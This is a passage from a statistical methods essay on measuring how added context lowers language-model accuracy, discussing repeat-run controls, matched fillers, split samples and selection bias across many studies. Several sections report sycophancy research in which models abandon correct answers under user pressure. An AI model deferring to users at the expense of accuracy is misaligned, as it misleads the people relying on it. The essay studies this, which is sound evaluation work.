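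The excess loss is 2.9%, or 20 questions, but overall accuracy falls by 4 points, or 40 questions. The other 20 are missing gains. Of the 100 borderline questions that the model got wrong on the selecting run, it would get 50 right on a repeat run but gets only 30 right with the context. In general, the fall in accuracy is

E[p − q] = E[p(p − q)] + E[(1 − p)(p − q)],

where the first term covers extra losses and the second covers missing gains. An evaluator who reruns only the baseline-correct set can't see the second term.

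Two contexts with very different effects can have the same excess loss. Suppose another context lowers the success rate on 100 of the always-solved questions from 100% to 80% and raises it on 100 of the never-solved ones from 0% to 20%. The model again loses 70 of 700 answers, for an excess loss of 2.9%, but its accuracy stays at 70%. This context damages reliable answers, while the earlier one only affected answers that were already unreliable. Excess loss can also be zero when the context has changed the success rates on many questions. If it raised half of the borderline questions to 70% and lowered the other half to 30%, the changes would cancel out.

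The subtraction works only if the repeat run uses the same settings as the context run. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026), a study of models that repeatedly receive their own output, compares pairs of runs that differ only in their random seed. In one experiment at temperature 0.8, this comparison gave a floor of about 35% for switching without intervention. The paper warns against applying that figure to other temperatures or prompt formats. The service must also generate new answers instead of returning stored ones, or the repeat-run loss will look like zero.

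### Why the selecting run can't serve as the baseline

An evaluator who already has baseline answers still needs to ask the same questions again, because the model's accuracy in the run used to select them is 100% by construction. Any later run can only match that or do worse.

The same problem affects developers who repair faults. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses and repairs an assistant for supercomputer users at Argonne National Laboratory. Each repair is tested with three runs: the current system ("before"), the current system again with stored answers bypassed ("null"), and the repaired system. The repaired system is compared only with the null run. In their experiments, about a quarter of responses changed between two runs of an unchanged system.

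The assistant often asked the user a clarifying question when it already had enough information to answer, so one repair changed its prompt. Jiang and colleagues tested the new prompt on 288 questions with two models.

| Clarifying questions, out of 288 | Before | Null | New prompt | Fall from "before" | Fall from null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 145 | 128 | 101 | 44 | 27 |
| GPT-5.6 | 69 | 68 | 37 | 32 | 31 |

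For Claude Opus 4.8, a comparison with "before" would count 17 improvements as effects of the new prompt even though they also appeared without it. For GPT-5.6, the choice of baseline hardly matters, but a developer can't know that without the null run. The bias would be much larger if the test used only the 145 questions on which Claude had shown the fault, since the "before" rate would then be 100%.

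Jiang and colleagues also require a repair's effect to exceed the number of individual responses that change in the null run. In one run, 27 of 188 responses changed, although the overall rate moved by only 1.6 points. They also count the opposite fault, where the assistant answers when it should have asked which system the user meant. With the new prompt, this count rose from 4 to 9 for Claude and from 17 to 24 for GPT-5.6.

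The null run can't show why the new prompt worked. Responses also changed on control questions that the repair wasn't meant to affect, so any edit to the prompt might have produced part of the effect. Jiang and colleagues conclude that separating the effect of the new instruction from the effect of editing the prompt would require a placebo prompt, one that differs from the original but lacks the new instruction.

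### Irrelevant text of the same length

A repeat run uses the original prompt, so it doesn't account for losses that any change to the prompt would cause. Chen and colleagues compared trivial rewording with rerunning and found that these losses can be larger than those from chance alone. To correct for them, researchers can replace the tested context with irrelevant text of the same length and subtract the resulting loss from the loss measured with the tested context.

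If r is the solve probability with the irrelevant text, this subtraction estimates E[p(r − q)] / E[p]. Suppose irrelevant text lowers the solve probability on the borderline questions in the running example from 50% to 40%, and a persona of the same length lowers it to 30%. The model then loses 50 of its 700 correct answers on a repeat run, 60 with irrelevant text and 70 with the persona. The persona therefore causes an excess loss of 20 answers, or 2.9%, half from adding any text of that length and half from what the persona says.

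Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* how much this second control can matter. They changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead rephrased one sentence without changing its meaning, the model changed its answer on 14.1%. An evaluator who compared results only with the original questions could have reported the 14.9% as gender bias.

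The researchers also reanalyzed an earlier study of how models advise patients, which had changed the patient's gender or writing style in 100 descriptions. They repeated its tests with two older Llama models. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, task and model, the edit's effect was larger than the variation between repeated runs. In 12 of those 14, the effect was no larger than that of a paraphrase that changed about as many words. Matching the amount of change mattered because, on one task, the smaller model changed its answer 6% of the time when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text and 14% of the time when it altered 60%.

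Gender may still have affected the models' answers. With 100 descriptions, the tests could miss a small effect, and Yang and colleagues note that some paraphrases may change the meaning slightly, which would make the control too strict. But their method can detect real effects, and it easily detected the gender change when the question was whether the patient was male. It also found that changing a biography's subject from a man to a woman shifted Qwen3-32B slightly towards "nurse" and away from "professor", although this added only 0.7 points to the share of answers that changed.

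When a study adds retrieved passages, a suitable control is an unrelated passage. Jiang and colleagues tested a new help page by inserting it into the prompt, and scored answers on how many of the needed facts they used. The score rose from 0.070 to 0.202 with the new page, but was 0.060 with an unrelated page of the same size, so the improvement came from the page's content rather than the extra text. Because the test skipped the search step, it shows the most the page could contribute if the assistant always found it.

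No filler is completely neutral, however, and different fillers affect different questions. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 pseudo-words, random word fragments, unrelated web pages and earlier unrelated questions, and measured how much each filler changed the solve rate on every question. The changes caused by different fillers had an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on a set of short factual questions. The effect also depends on length. The changes caused by 10 tokens (words or word fragments) of pseudo-words had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. A short filler is therefore a poor control for a long document, and an evaluator who tries only one filler can't tell whether its effect is typical.

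### Deleting only the tested line

When the context comes after the model's first answer, the evaluator can replay the whole conversation with only the tested line deleted as the control. A fresh run is not a suitable control here. A model tends to repeat its earlier answer when that answer is in the conversation, so its answer may change much less often than it would between two separate runs.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) introduces SycoLens, a test built around this control that measures sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Each replay contains a question, an answer already in place, one line from the user, and a request to answer again. The control omits the user's line and keeps every other character the same. The line's effect is the share of replays in which the model abandons its answer, minus the corresponding share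 in the control.

Huang and Zhang made about 760,000 of these replays with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Of the nine user lines they used, some asserted the opposite answer with more or less confidence, one supported the model's answer, and others objected or insulted the model without naming an answer. For the main questions, the models read 240 short stories and judged whether each narrator had acted wrongly. These questions have no agreed correct answer, so the results measure changed verdicts rather than lost correct answers. Six of the models also did arithmetic problems with known answers.

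The arithmetic problems show why the control has to keep the model's earlier answer. On the longest problems they were given, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed at most 1.1% of their answers when the user said nothing, whereas fresh answers would have disagreed with the earlier ones 27% to 41% of the time. Subtracting a fresh repeat run would therefore have removed far too much and could have hidden a real effect of pressure. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers without any pressure, and a raw rate would have included those changes as sycophancy.

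The same reasoning applies to the causal judgments in the earlier table of challenged answers. Only a replay without the challenge could show how many of those answers the models would have changed from right to wrong anyway.

#### Answers the model was unsure of

Before the replays, Huang and Zhang asked each model for its verdict on every story 21 times. They compared stories on which all 21 verdicts agreed with stories near the model's boundary, on which at least four verdicts differed from the majority. Across ten models, a fairly confident opposing opinion had an effect 39.7 points larger on the stories near the boundary. For a mild objection that named no answer, the difference was 36.5 points.

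Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned its verdict 25.5 points more often than in the control across all the stories, but 91.7 points more often on the ten near its boundary. The average therefore understates how easily a user can sway an uncertain model. Even on stories where it had always given the same verdict, the effect was 17.5 points. Such stories were so common that they accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models most affected by opinions. Claude Opus 5 showed no clear effect from either line, even near its boundary, and GPT-6 Astra changed only 2 of 24,000 verdicts.

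This pattern supports the earlier concern about requiring several correct runs. If pressure affects a benchmark's questions as it affected these stories, that requirement would discard the questions where pressure lowers scores the most.

#### Returning to the usual answer

The main replays started from verdicts that the model gave most of the time. Huang and Zhang then started replays from verdicts the model had given on only a few of the 21 occasions. Nine of ten models abandoned these verdicts 32.5 to 76.8 points more often when a user disagreed than in the control.

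The models went back to their usual verdict almost regardless of what the user's line said, so most of the change seems to be regression to the mean within a conversation rather than deference to the user. Nearly any comment can trigger it. Deleting the user's line doesn't control for this effect, because a model that receives no comment mostly keeps the verdict already in place. What the user says still has some influence, since a line supporting the minority verdict made eight of the ten models less likely to abandon it.

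A baseline-correct set based on a single run will contain some answers that the model got right by chance. If a model solves a question on one run in five, and one of those runs is used to select the questions, a later objection may only return it to its usual wrong answer. Including only correct answers that the model gives on most runs avoids much of this problem.

#### Other things the subtraction can hide

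When a control rate is subtracted from a test rate, the result depends as much on the control as on the test. On 21 arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer with a prepared one that gave either the verdict alone or the verdict with the calculated value. In the control runs, which applied no pressure, the model abandoned the verdict alone 13.3% of the time and the verdict with the value 2.4% of the time. Under a fairly confident opposing opinion, it abandoned the verdict with the value 5.7 percentage points more often than the verdict alone. Subtracting the control rates widens that gap to nearly 17 points, about two thirds of which comes from the controls. Anyone who sees only the subtracted figures could think that stating the value made the answer much easier to overturn.

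Arithmetic also makes it possible to separate useful changes from harmful ones, which a single rate of changed answers would combine. When the user disagreed, Sonnet 4.6 was 51.1 points more likely to abandon wrong answers than correct ones, after subtracting the controls, and it often redid the calculation in its reply. Haiku 4.5 was 16.5 points more likely to abandon correct answers than wrong ones, and most of its changes came without visible calculation.

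The models' ranking also depends on which line is tested. When the models answered in their own words, their ranking under opposing opinions was almost unrelated to their ranking under objections that named no answer. GPT-5 mini moved by 38.1 points under a fairly confident opinion but by only 4.7 under a mild objection. When the models had to answer yes or no, the two rankings became more alike, but pressure also pushed many models towards "no" whatever the question was. A matched control isolates the effect of one line in one format, so the result may not apply to another line or format.

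### A comparison that changed two things

A useful control differs from the tested condition in only one respect. SycEval, a 2025 sycophancy benchmark, found that models gave way more often to objections raised before they answered than to objections raised afterwards, and attributed the difference to timing. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that the wording also differed. In the two mildest of SycEval's four strengths of objection, the early version named a specific answer, while the later version only said that the model was wrong.

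Gupta and colleagues added the missing condition, a later objection that names an answer. Comparing it with the original later objection isolates the effect of naming an answer, and comparing it with the early objection isolates the effect of timing. They measured the follow rate, which is how often the model's final answer matches the one the user favors, whether or not that answer is correct.

| Model and type of question | Early minus later, as in SycEval | Effect of naming an answer | Effect of objecting early |
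|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +31.4 | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | +15.8 | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +34.4 | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, free answers | +12.4 | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free answers | +20.8 | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

All figures are in percentage points. When both objections name an answer, the timing effect reverses in three of the five cases. The original comparison still appears to confirm SycEval's conclusion because it is positive in every row, but it is the sum of the two separate effects, apart from rounding.

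In Llama's free-answer results, the naming effect varied with the strength of the objection. It was 49.5 points for the mildest level and 47.5 for the next, but only a few points for the two strongest, where SycEval's later objections already named an answer. This is what one would expect if naming caused the difference. The audit can't show how much of SycEval's published gap of about 5 points on mathematics questions came from naming, because SycEval tested different models and combined all four strengths.

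The follow rate includes cases where the user is right, so it is not a conditional loss. Gupta and colleagues report these cases separately. On the 42 questions that Qwen2.5-3B first answered correctly, it gave way to 18.5% of the original later objections, 43.5% of later objections that named an answer, and 24.6% of early objections. Naming an answer raised its conditional loss by 25 points. For Qwen3-4B, the corresponding rates were 2.0%, 1.0% and 6.9%, so naming an answer didn't raise its loss. Its higher follow rate came from questions it had first got wrong. The separate rates for Qwen2.5-3B imply an overall timing effect of about −7 points instead of the published −14.3, which is still a reversal.

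The position of a formatting instruction can change the result. SycEval's objections end by asking for a concise answer. When Gupta and colleagues moved that request unchanged from the objection to the original question, Llama's conditional loss on free answers fell from 54.7% to 42.8%. The move made no meaningful difference to Qwen3-4B's overall rate of giving way. An evaluator who deletes such an objection also removes the formatting instruction, and may then mistake the instruction's effect for the effect of pressure.

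### Splitting runs between selection and measurement

A repeat run is the smallest example of a split sample, in which some runs choose the questions and others measure the baseline. An evaluator with 20 baseline runs might use ten to find the questions the model usually solves and the other ten to measure its accuracy on them without the context. Subtracting its accuracy with the context from this baseline gives the average drop on the chosen questions.

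The excess-loss formula extends to any selection rule. If w(p) is the chance that the rule selects a question with solve probability p, the difference estimates E[w(p)(p − q)] / E[w(p)]. Here w(p) is p if the rule requires one correct run and p³ if it requires three. Splitting the runs removes the bias from lucky selection, but the result still applies only to the kind of question the rule selects. To use all the data, the evaluator can swap the two halves, repeat the calculation and average the results.

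Zhang and colleagues used both subtraction and splitting to measure how much irrelevant text harms the worst-affected tenth of a benchmark's questions. Choosing the worst tenth by noisy measurements exaggerates the harm, just as choosing questions the model previously answered correctly exaggerates the loss. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the apparent fall was 20.6 points. To estimate how much of this was due to chance, they repeatedly simulated baseline and context runs, drawing both from the model's answers without context. The worst tenth in these simulations fell by 10.6 points, and subtracting this from the apparent fall leaves 10.0. When they used half of the real runs to choose the questions and the other half to measure the fall, they got 12.0 points.

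The split-sample estimate is higher than the subtraction estimate for 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. A likely reason is that the subtraction assumes that only chance decides which questions are in the worst tenth. If the context does harm some questions, they leave less room in that group for questions that are there by chance, so subtracting the full chance effect removes too much. The split-sample estimate may also be a little low, because noise in selecting the worst tenth means that it misses some of the questions that the context harms most.

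Using the same runs for two measures can also create a false relationship between them or exaggerate a real one. Zhang and colleagues tested whether context has more effect on questions that the model is unsure of. The correlation between uncertainty and change was 0.66 when both measures used the same baseline runs, but 0.21 when they used separate runs. A relationship remained, but shared noise had made it look much stronger.

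#### False forgetting from a noisy maximum

Splitting runs matters even more when the baseline is the best of several measurements. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) studied whether models forget how to solve problems during reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They tested a model at many points during training and defined its unrecovered loss on each problem as its best success rate so far minus its current one.

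This definition produces false forgetting if the evaluator uses the highest measured rate. Suppose a model always has a 50% chance of solving a problem, and an evaluator tests it once at each of two points. The model has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once, so its expected best rate is 75%, while its expected current rate is 50%. On average, the evaluator would report a loss of 25 points although nothing had changed. Sampling more responses at each point reduces this error, but testing at more points increases it, because each point adds another chance of a lucky high score.

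Shen and colleagues correct this with cross-fitting. They collect 160 responses to each problem at each point and divide them randomly into two groups of 80. They use one group to find the point with the best success rate and the other to measure the success rate at that point. They then swap the groups, average the two results, and repeat the procedure with 100 random divisions. In the example of the unchanged model, cross-fitting with two responses at each point instead of one gives an expected loss of zero.

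The corrected figure tends to be too low, because the point chosen using one group may not be the true best, and the rate measured there with the other group will then be lower. A clearly positive result is therefore good evidence of real forgetting. For Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, average accuracy rose from 23.7% to 34.4% during ordinary training, but the unrecovered loss was 17.5 points. Training that also reused the model's earlier correct solutions reduced this loss to 4.5 points and raised final accuracy to 41.3%.

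To judge a single problem, Shen and colleagues calculate how large a change chance could produce between two points if the success rate stayed the same. They pool the correct responses from both points and calculate how unevenly chance would divide them. By this method, a fall from 18 correct responses out of 20 to 12 out of 20 is not clear evidence of a change, since chance would produce a difference at least that large about 6% of the time.

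Splitting the questions into two halves tests whether a result carries over to new questions. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) uses this kind of split to examine how much a leaderboard exaggerates the score of its top model. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, the paper repeatedly chose the best model on a random half of the tasks and then checked its score on the other half. The winner scored an average of 1.96 points higher on the half used to choose it, and a statistical correction reduced the difference to 0.18. To test whether context harmed particular answers, an evaluator has to keep the questions the same and split the runs instead.

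## Comparing models that answered different questions correctly

Control runs separate the context's effect from chance for one model, but they don't make two models' scores comparable, because each model is scored only on the questions it answered correctly without the added context. A stronger model's set includes more hard questions. If adding context turns correct answers into wrong ones more often on hard questions, the stronger model can look more fragile for that reason alone.

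### Equal fragility, unequal scores

Suppose a benchmark has 500 easy and 500 hard questions, and that adding a context affects every model at the same rates. Of the questions it previously answered correctly, each model now gets wrong 5% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones.

| Model | Easy questions right, then lost | Hard questions right, then lost | Conditional loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 400, then 20 | 100, then 30 | 50 of 500 (10.0%) |
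| Strong | 500, then 25 | 400, then 120 | 145 of 900 (16.1%) |

The context affects the two models identically on each kind of question. The strong model scores worse because hard questions make up 44% of its baseline-correct set but only 20% of the weak model's. It could score worse even if the context hurt it less than the weak model on both kinds. If it lost 4% of its easy answers and 25% of its hard ones, it would lose 120 of 900, or 13.3%, still more than the weak model's 10%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

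The example assumes that models lose correct answers to hard questions more easily, and some evidence supports this. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked each question eight times, changing only the order of the answer options. They counted an initially correct answer as lost if the model got the question wrong in any later presentation. On ten-option questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark, two versions of Jev (the option-picking model described earlier) lost 16% to 20% of their correct answers on easy questions, 28% on medium ones and 50% to 53% on hard ones. Some of this increase is probably regression to the mean, because correct answers to hard questions are more often lucky. Huang and Zhang subtracted a control and still found much larger effects on stories near a model's boundary.

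Other results go the other way. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) tests whether a problem's difficulty predicts how robust a reasoning model's answer to it is. The chance that a problem with a robust answer ranked as easier than one with a fragile answer was 88% on one set of problems and 35% on another, where 50% means no relationship. Much of the reversal may come from one family of tests, which covered 88% of the easiest problems in the second set but only 45% of the hardest.

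*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured how firmly a model held each answer by how much more probable it was than a wrong alternative. When a user objected and named another answer, most of the models trained to act as assistants gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. With that kind of context, the mix of questions each model had answered correctly would matter much less. Evaluators therefore need to measure how loss varies with question difficulty for each kind of context before deciding how much to distrust a comparison.

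### The gap between correct answers and all answers

In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) derive a formula for the effect of scoring only correct answers. They study whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer. Researchers often test this by editing a reasoning step and checking whether the answer changes accordingly, and some apply the test only where the original answer was correct.

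For each task, let C be 1 if the model answers the original version correctly and 0 otherwise. Let A be 1 if the model responds appropriately to the edit and 0 otherwise (A here is the outcome on one task, not the baseline accuracy). The average of A over all tasks is E[A]. Because both variables are 0 or 1, the average over correctly answered tasks is E[AC]/E[C]. The gap between the two scores is

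E[AC]/E[C] − E[A] = (E[AC] − E[A]E[C]) / E[C] = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1).

The covariance, Cov(A, C), is positive if the model responds appropriately more often on tasks it originally got right. This follows from algebra and needs no assumption about why A and C are related. The gap is zero if A and C are uncorrelated or if the model answers everything correctly.

The same formula explains the easy/hard example. Here A is each question's chance of losing a correct answer, which is 5% or 30% and averages 17.5% over the benchmark. For the weak model, the covariance is −0.0375 and the share correct is 0.5, so its score is 7.5 points below that average. For the strong model, the covariance is −0.0125 and the share correct is 0.9, so its score is only 1.4 points below. Both scores understate the context's average harm across the benchmark, but the weak model's score understates it more.

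#### What the arithmetic experiments found

Pan and Pan tested the formula on arithmetic tasks in which each step uses the results of earlier ones. They gave the model the original task and then, in a separate prompt, the same task with one intermediate value replaced. A program calculated the correct answer to both, so they could score the model's answer to the edited task even when it had answered the original incorrectly.

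| Model | Tasks | Original accuracy | Score on all tasks | Score on tasks it got right | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | +1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | +2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | +7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | +6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |

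GLM-5.3's gap arises because it responded appropriately to 299 of the 515 edits on tasks it had originally got right, but to only 208 of the 485 on tasks it had got wrong. The two less accurate models have the larger gaps, as in the easy/hard example, but the intervals are too wide to establish a trend.

Difficulty could be one link between A and C, because a hard task can make both the original answer and the response to the edit more likely to fail. Pan and Pan used the number of operations they could edit in a task as a rough measure of difficulty. Differences between tasks with different counts accounted for 42.8% of GLM-5.3's gap, or 3.1 points, with an interval from 27% to 69%, and the rest came from differences among tasks with the same count. The count is an imperfect measure, since GLM-5.3's score after the edit fell from 92% with one operation to 38% with three, then rose to 55%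 with eleven.

The other pathway involves shortcuts. A model can reach a correct answer by reasoning or by a shortcut, such as copying a value left in the prompt. Even if the two are unrelated across all tasks of equal difficulty, they become related among correct answers, because a correct answer that didn't come from reasoning usually came from a shortcut. Statisticians call this collider bias. In Pan and Pan's simulations, it could reverse the ranking of two models, but reversals were common only when reasoning without a shortcut almost never succeeded.

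Their main experiments detected no shortcut use. However, 72% of the planted values were correct, and the detector could miss a model that silently copied one of them. The data therefore support difficulty as a partial explanation but do not show whether shortcuts also contributed.

#### What carries over to context loss

Pan and Pan's outcome is the response to an edited reasoning step, so their 7.4 points are not an estimate of bias in context scores. The identity does carry over, because it holds for any outcome that can be scored on every question. With solve probabilities p without the context and q with it, the outcome is the drop, p − q. The score on the baseline-correct set is then the excess loss, the score on all questions is the fall in accuracy, and

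excess loss − fall in accuracy = Cov(p, p − q) / E[p].

In the earlier 600/200/200 example, the difference is −1.1 points because the context hurt performance only on the borderline questions, which count for less in excess loss.

The experiment also resembles a context test more than its subject suggests. The model solved each edited task from scratch, so A measures whether it solved a slightly changed problem. A model that solves one version of a problem is more likely to solve a close variant, which may explain much of the gap that operation count leaves unexplained.

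Pan and Pan also inspected 18 papers on reasoning faithfulness and related tests, and found that researchers often use different selection rules within one paper. *Thought Anchors* (2025), for example, uses only correct answers for one benchmark and a balanced mix of correct and incorrect ones for another. Other papers select cases where two predictions agree, or filter only their training data. Readers therefore have to check the denominator of each result separately. Pan and Pan chose the papers for comparison instead of sampling the field, so we can't tell from their review how common correct-only scoring is.

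### Three ways to compare models

Evaluators can compare models only on questions that every model answered correctly, reweight each model's questions by difficulty, or score all the questions. The table shows each method applied to the easy/hard example, assuming that the strong model correctly answered all 500 questions that the weak model did.

| Measure | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
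| Loss on each model's own correct answers | 10.0% | 16.1% |
| Loss on the shared-correct set | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Loss with easy and hard questions weighted equally | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Lost answers as a share of all questions | 5.0% | 14.5% |

#### Using only the shared-correct set

Song and colleagues compared the two versions of Jev with six models that write text. They defined retention as the share of the questions a model first answered correctly that it also answered correctly in all eight presentations. This is stricter than one minus the loss in a single context run. They calculated retention on each model's own correct answers and then on the shared-correct set, the 487 of 1,700 questions that all eight models first answered correctly. For four of the models, they also report the loss over eight requests with the options in the original order.

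| Model | Loss with reordering, own set | Loss with reordering, shared set | Loss without reordering, own set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 27.0% | 15.0% | 9.2% |
| Jev 1.14 | 27.8% | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 35.9% | 15.2% | 32.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 48.0% | 30.4% | 42.1% |

Qwen looks clearly worse than Jev when each model is scored on its own correct answers, but the difference disappears on the shared set. The selection effect would produce this pattern, because Qwen answered more questions correctly to begin with. On the shared set, GLM still loses about twice as many answers as Jev, and GPT-6.1-sol, whose loss falls from 11.1% to 1.6%, still loses far fewer than the others.

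The last column shows that reordering adds only 3.6 points to Qwen's loss, compared with 18 to 19 for Jev, because Qwen loses nearly as many answers on a repeat run with nothing changed. Matching the questions corrected for the models having answered different questions correctly, but not for regression to the mean. A fair comparison of the effect of reordering would need both corrections, with the repeat-run loss measured on the 487 shared questions.

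A shared set can put the weaker model at a disadvantage. If a strong model always solves 100 questions and a weak one solves each of them half the time, both will answer about 50 correctly on the first run, and those form the shared set. When both models repeat the same prompts, the weak model will miss about 25 of the 50 and the strong model will miss none.

The main drawback is that the weakest model determines which questions the others are tested on. The shared set can't be larger than the smallest individual set, and it consists mostly of questions that are easy enough for the weakest model. In the easy/hard example, it excludes 300 of the strong model's hard questions, where that model is most likely to fail when context is added. Adding one weak model changes every model's score, so scores on shared sets from two papers aren't comparable.

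Keeping only the questions that every model answered correctly also removes a larger share of some subjects or benchmarks than of others. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 medical questions, and all twelve answered 1,448 of them (47%) correctly. On MedBullets, one of its four benchmarks, all twelve answered only 99 of 303 (33%) correctly. MedBullets supplies 9.9% of the questions but would supply only 6.8% of a shared set. Small sets make estimates unstable. Gupta and colleagues estimated the effect of moving a formatting instruction at 14.3 points on the 42 questions that Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly, but at 19.0 points on the 36 of those that another model also answered correctly.

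An evaluator can sometimes tell which model the selection of questions favors without building a shared set. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) asked five models questions about images, then asserted a wrong answer, and scored each model only on the questions it had originally answered correctly. Their percentages imply that these sets ranged from 214 questions for Mistral Small 4 to 308 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. When the wrong answer was asserted along with the question, Mistral adopted it 59.6% of the time on average and Gemini 17.0%. If Gemini's extra questions were harder and its correct answers to them easier to overturn, the selection understated its lead.

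#### Reweighting by difficulty

Reweighting keeps all the questions each model answered correctly at baseline but gives each difficulty level the same weight across models. In the easy/hard example, the weak model answers 80% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones correctly. The evaluator weights each correctly answered question by one divided by the rate for its difficulty level, so each easy question counts 1.25 times and each hard one five times. The 400 easy and 100 hard questions then count as 500 each, and the weighted loss is 17.5%. The same procedure also gives 17.5% for the strong model.

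The difficulty ratings can come from the benchmark's own labels or from other models' answers. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimates them with the Rasch model from educational testing. The Rasch model gives each language model an ability and each question a difficulty, and assumes that ability minus difficulty equals the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). An evaluator should leave the runs being compared out of this estimate, because a lucky correct answer could make that question look easier.

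Reweighting works only if, at each difficulty level, the context affects the questions a model got right in the same way as those it got wrong. Pan and Pan could check a similar assumption because they had scored every task. GLM-5.3's true score on all tasks was 50.7%, and its score on correct answers was 58.1%. Reweighting by operation count lowered the second figure to 55.5% or 56.4%, depending on the method, which removed only 23% to 34% of the gap. The rest remained because tasks with the same number of operations still differed in ways that affected the score.

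Weighting also makes the result less precise. The weak model's 100 hard questions supply half of its weighted score, so a few chance losses among them can change the result a lot. If it had answered no hard questions correctly, no weighting could show how it handles context on them. Reporting the loss separately for easy and hard questions has the same limits but lets readers see which results are based on few questions.

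*The Masked Advantage* (2026) avoids weighting by comparing log-odds. It compares models' answers to the same questions in different languages and assumes that each question is equally difficult in every language. Under the Rasch model, difficulty then cancels when the log-odds for one language are subtracted from those for another. Applied to context, the method would measure how far the context shifts each model's log-odds of answering correctly. A shift of −1 lowers a 95% chance to 87% and a 50% chance to 27%, so the same shift can produce much larger losses on questions that are harder for the model. The method needs repeated runs or a fitted statistical model, and it gives a misleading average if the context shifts the log-odds by different amounts on easy and hard questions.

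Yao and colleagues instead match answers by how firmly the model holds them. They reason that a model may abandon fewer answers only because it started with a larger lead for each one. They sort each model's correct answers by this lead, divide them into fifths, and compare different user suggestions within each fifth. The fifths are set separately for each model, so the most firmly held fifth in one model may be only as firm as a middle fifth in another. Comparing models this way would require the same cut-off points for all of them and access to their answer probabilities.

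#### Scoring every question

Pan and Pan recommend scoring all tasks whenever the outcome can be measured on all of them. This removes selection on correctness, but it only partly helps when measuring context loss, because a weak model has fewer correct answers to lose. In the easy/hard example, dividing the number of lost answers by the total number of questions makes the misleading difference between the models larger. The fall in accuracy has the same problem, and it also lets newly correct answers cancel out lost ones.

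Another option is to count every change of answer, including changes from one wrong answer to another. This uses all the questions, but a model that repeats its mistakes can look stable. When Song and colleagues reordered the options on LEXam, a set of legal exam questions, an imitation of Jev changed its answers less often than Jev 1.14 did but lost a larger share of its correct answers (20.5% against 17.9%).

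A company that already uses a model needs to know how much accuracy that model loses on the questions it previously answered correctly. To show that one model loses less accuracy than another when context is added, researchers need a shared set of questions or results broken down by difficulty, along with repeat runs on the same questions.

### Selecting questions by what happens after the context is added

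The set of questions answered correctly at baseline differs between models, but for any one model it stays the same whichever context is added. An evaluator can therefore use it to fairly compare two personas on the same model. If the evaluator then drops questions based on the model's responses with context added, the remaining questions differ between contexts, and even a single model's scores no longer cover the same questions.

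*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) gives a clear example, although it involves further training instead of added context. Han trained a version of Qwen3.8-27B first to write in a different style and then to answer socially loaded questions more safely. The test included 8,139 questions about people that the accompanying text didn't give enough information to answer. The correct reply was "unknown", and the other options either matched or contradicted a social stereotype.

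| | Before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Replied "unknown" | 6,519 | 7,416 |
| Stereotyped answer | 1,397 | 535 |
| Counter-stereotyped answer | 223 | 40 |
| Unreadable reply | 0 | 148 |
| Stereotyped share of the answers given | 86.2% | 93.0% |

Stereotyped answers fell by 62% and counter-stereotyped answers fell by 82%, so the stereotyped share of the answers given rose by nearly seven points. Someone who saw only that share could conclude that safety training had made the model more prejudiced.

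Han compared the model's answers to individual questions before and after safety training. Of the 535 stereotyped answers after training, 517 had been stereotyped before, and only 11 were on questions where the model had previously replied "unknown". The model answered 1,631 questions in at least one of the two tests but only 564 in both, an overlap of 35%. On those 564, the stereotyped share fell only from 93.4% to 92.9%. The overall rise from 86% to 93% therefore came from the change in which questions the model answered. The 564 questions are a selected group, so their steady share doesn't prove that the model's underlying preferences stayed the same.

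Han also splits the change in stereotyped answers, as a share of all questions, exactly into the part due to answering more or less often and the part due to a change in the stereotyped share among the answers. Between the original model and the safety-trained one, the first part was −9.6 points and the second +0.4. Someone evaluating the effect of added context can likewise report the answer rate next to the accuracy of the answers given.

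#### Refusals and unreadable replies

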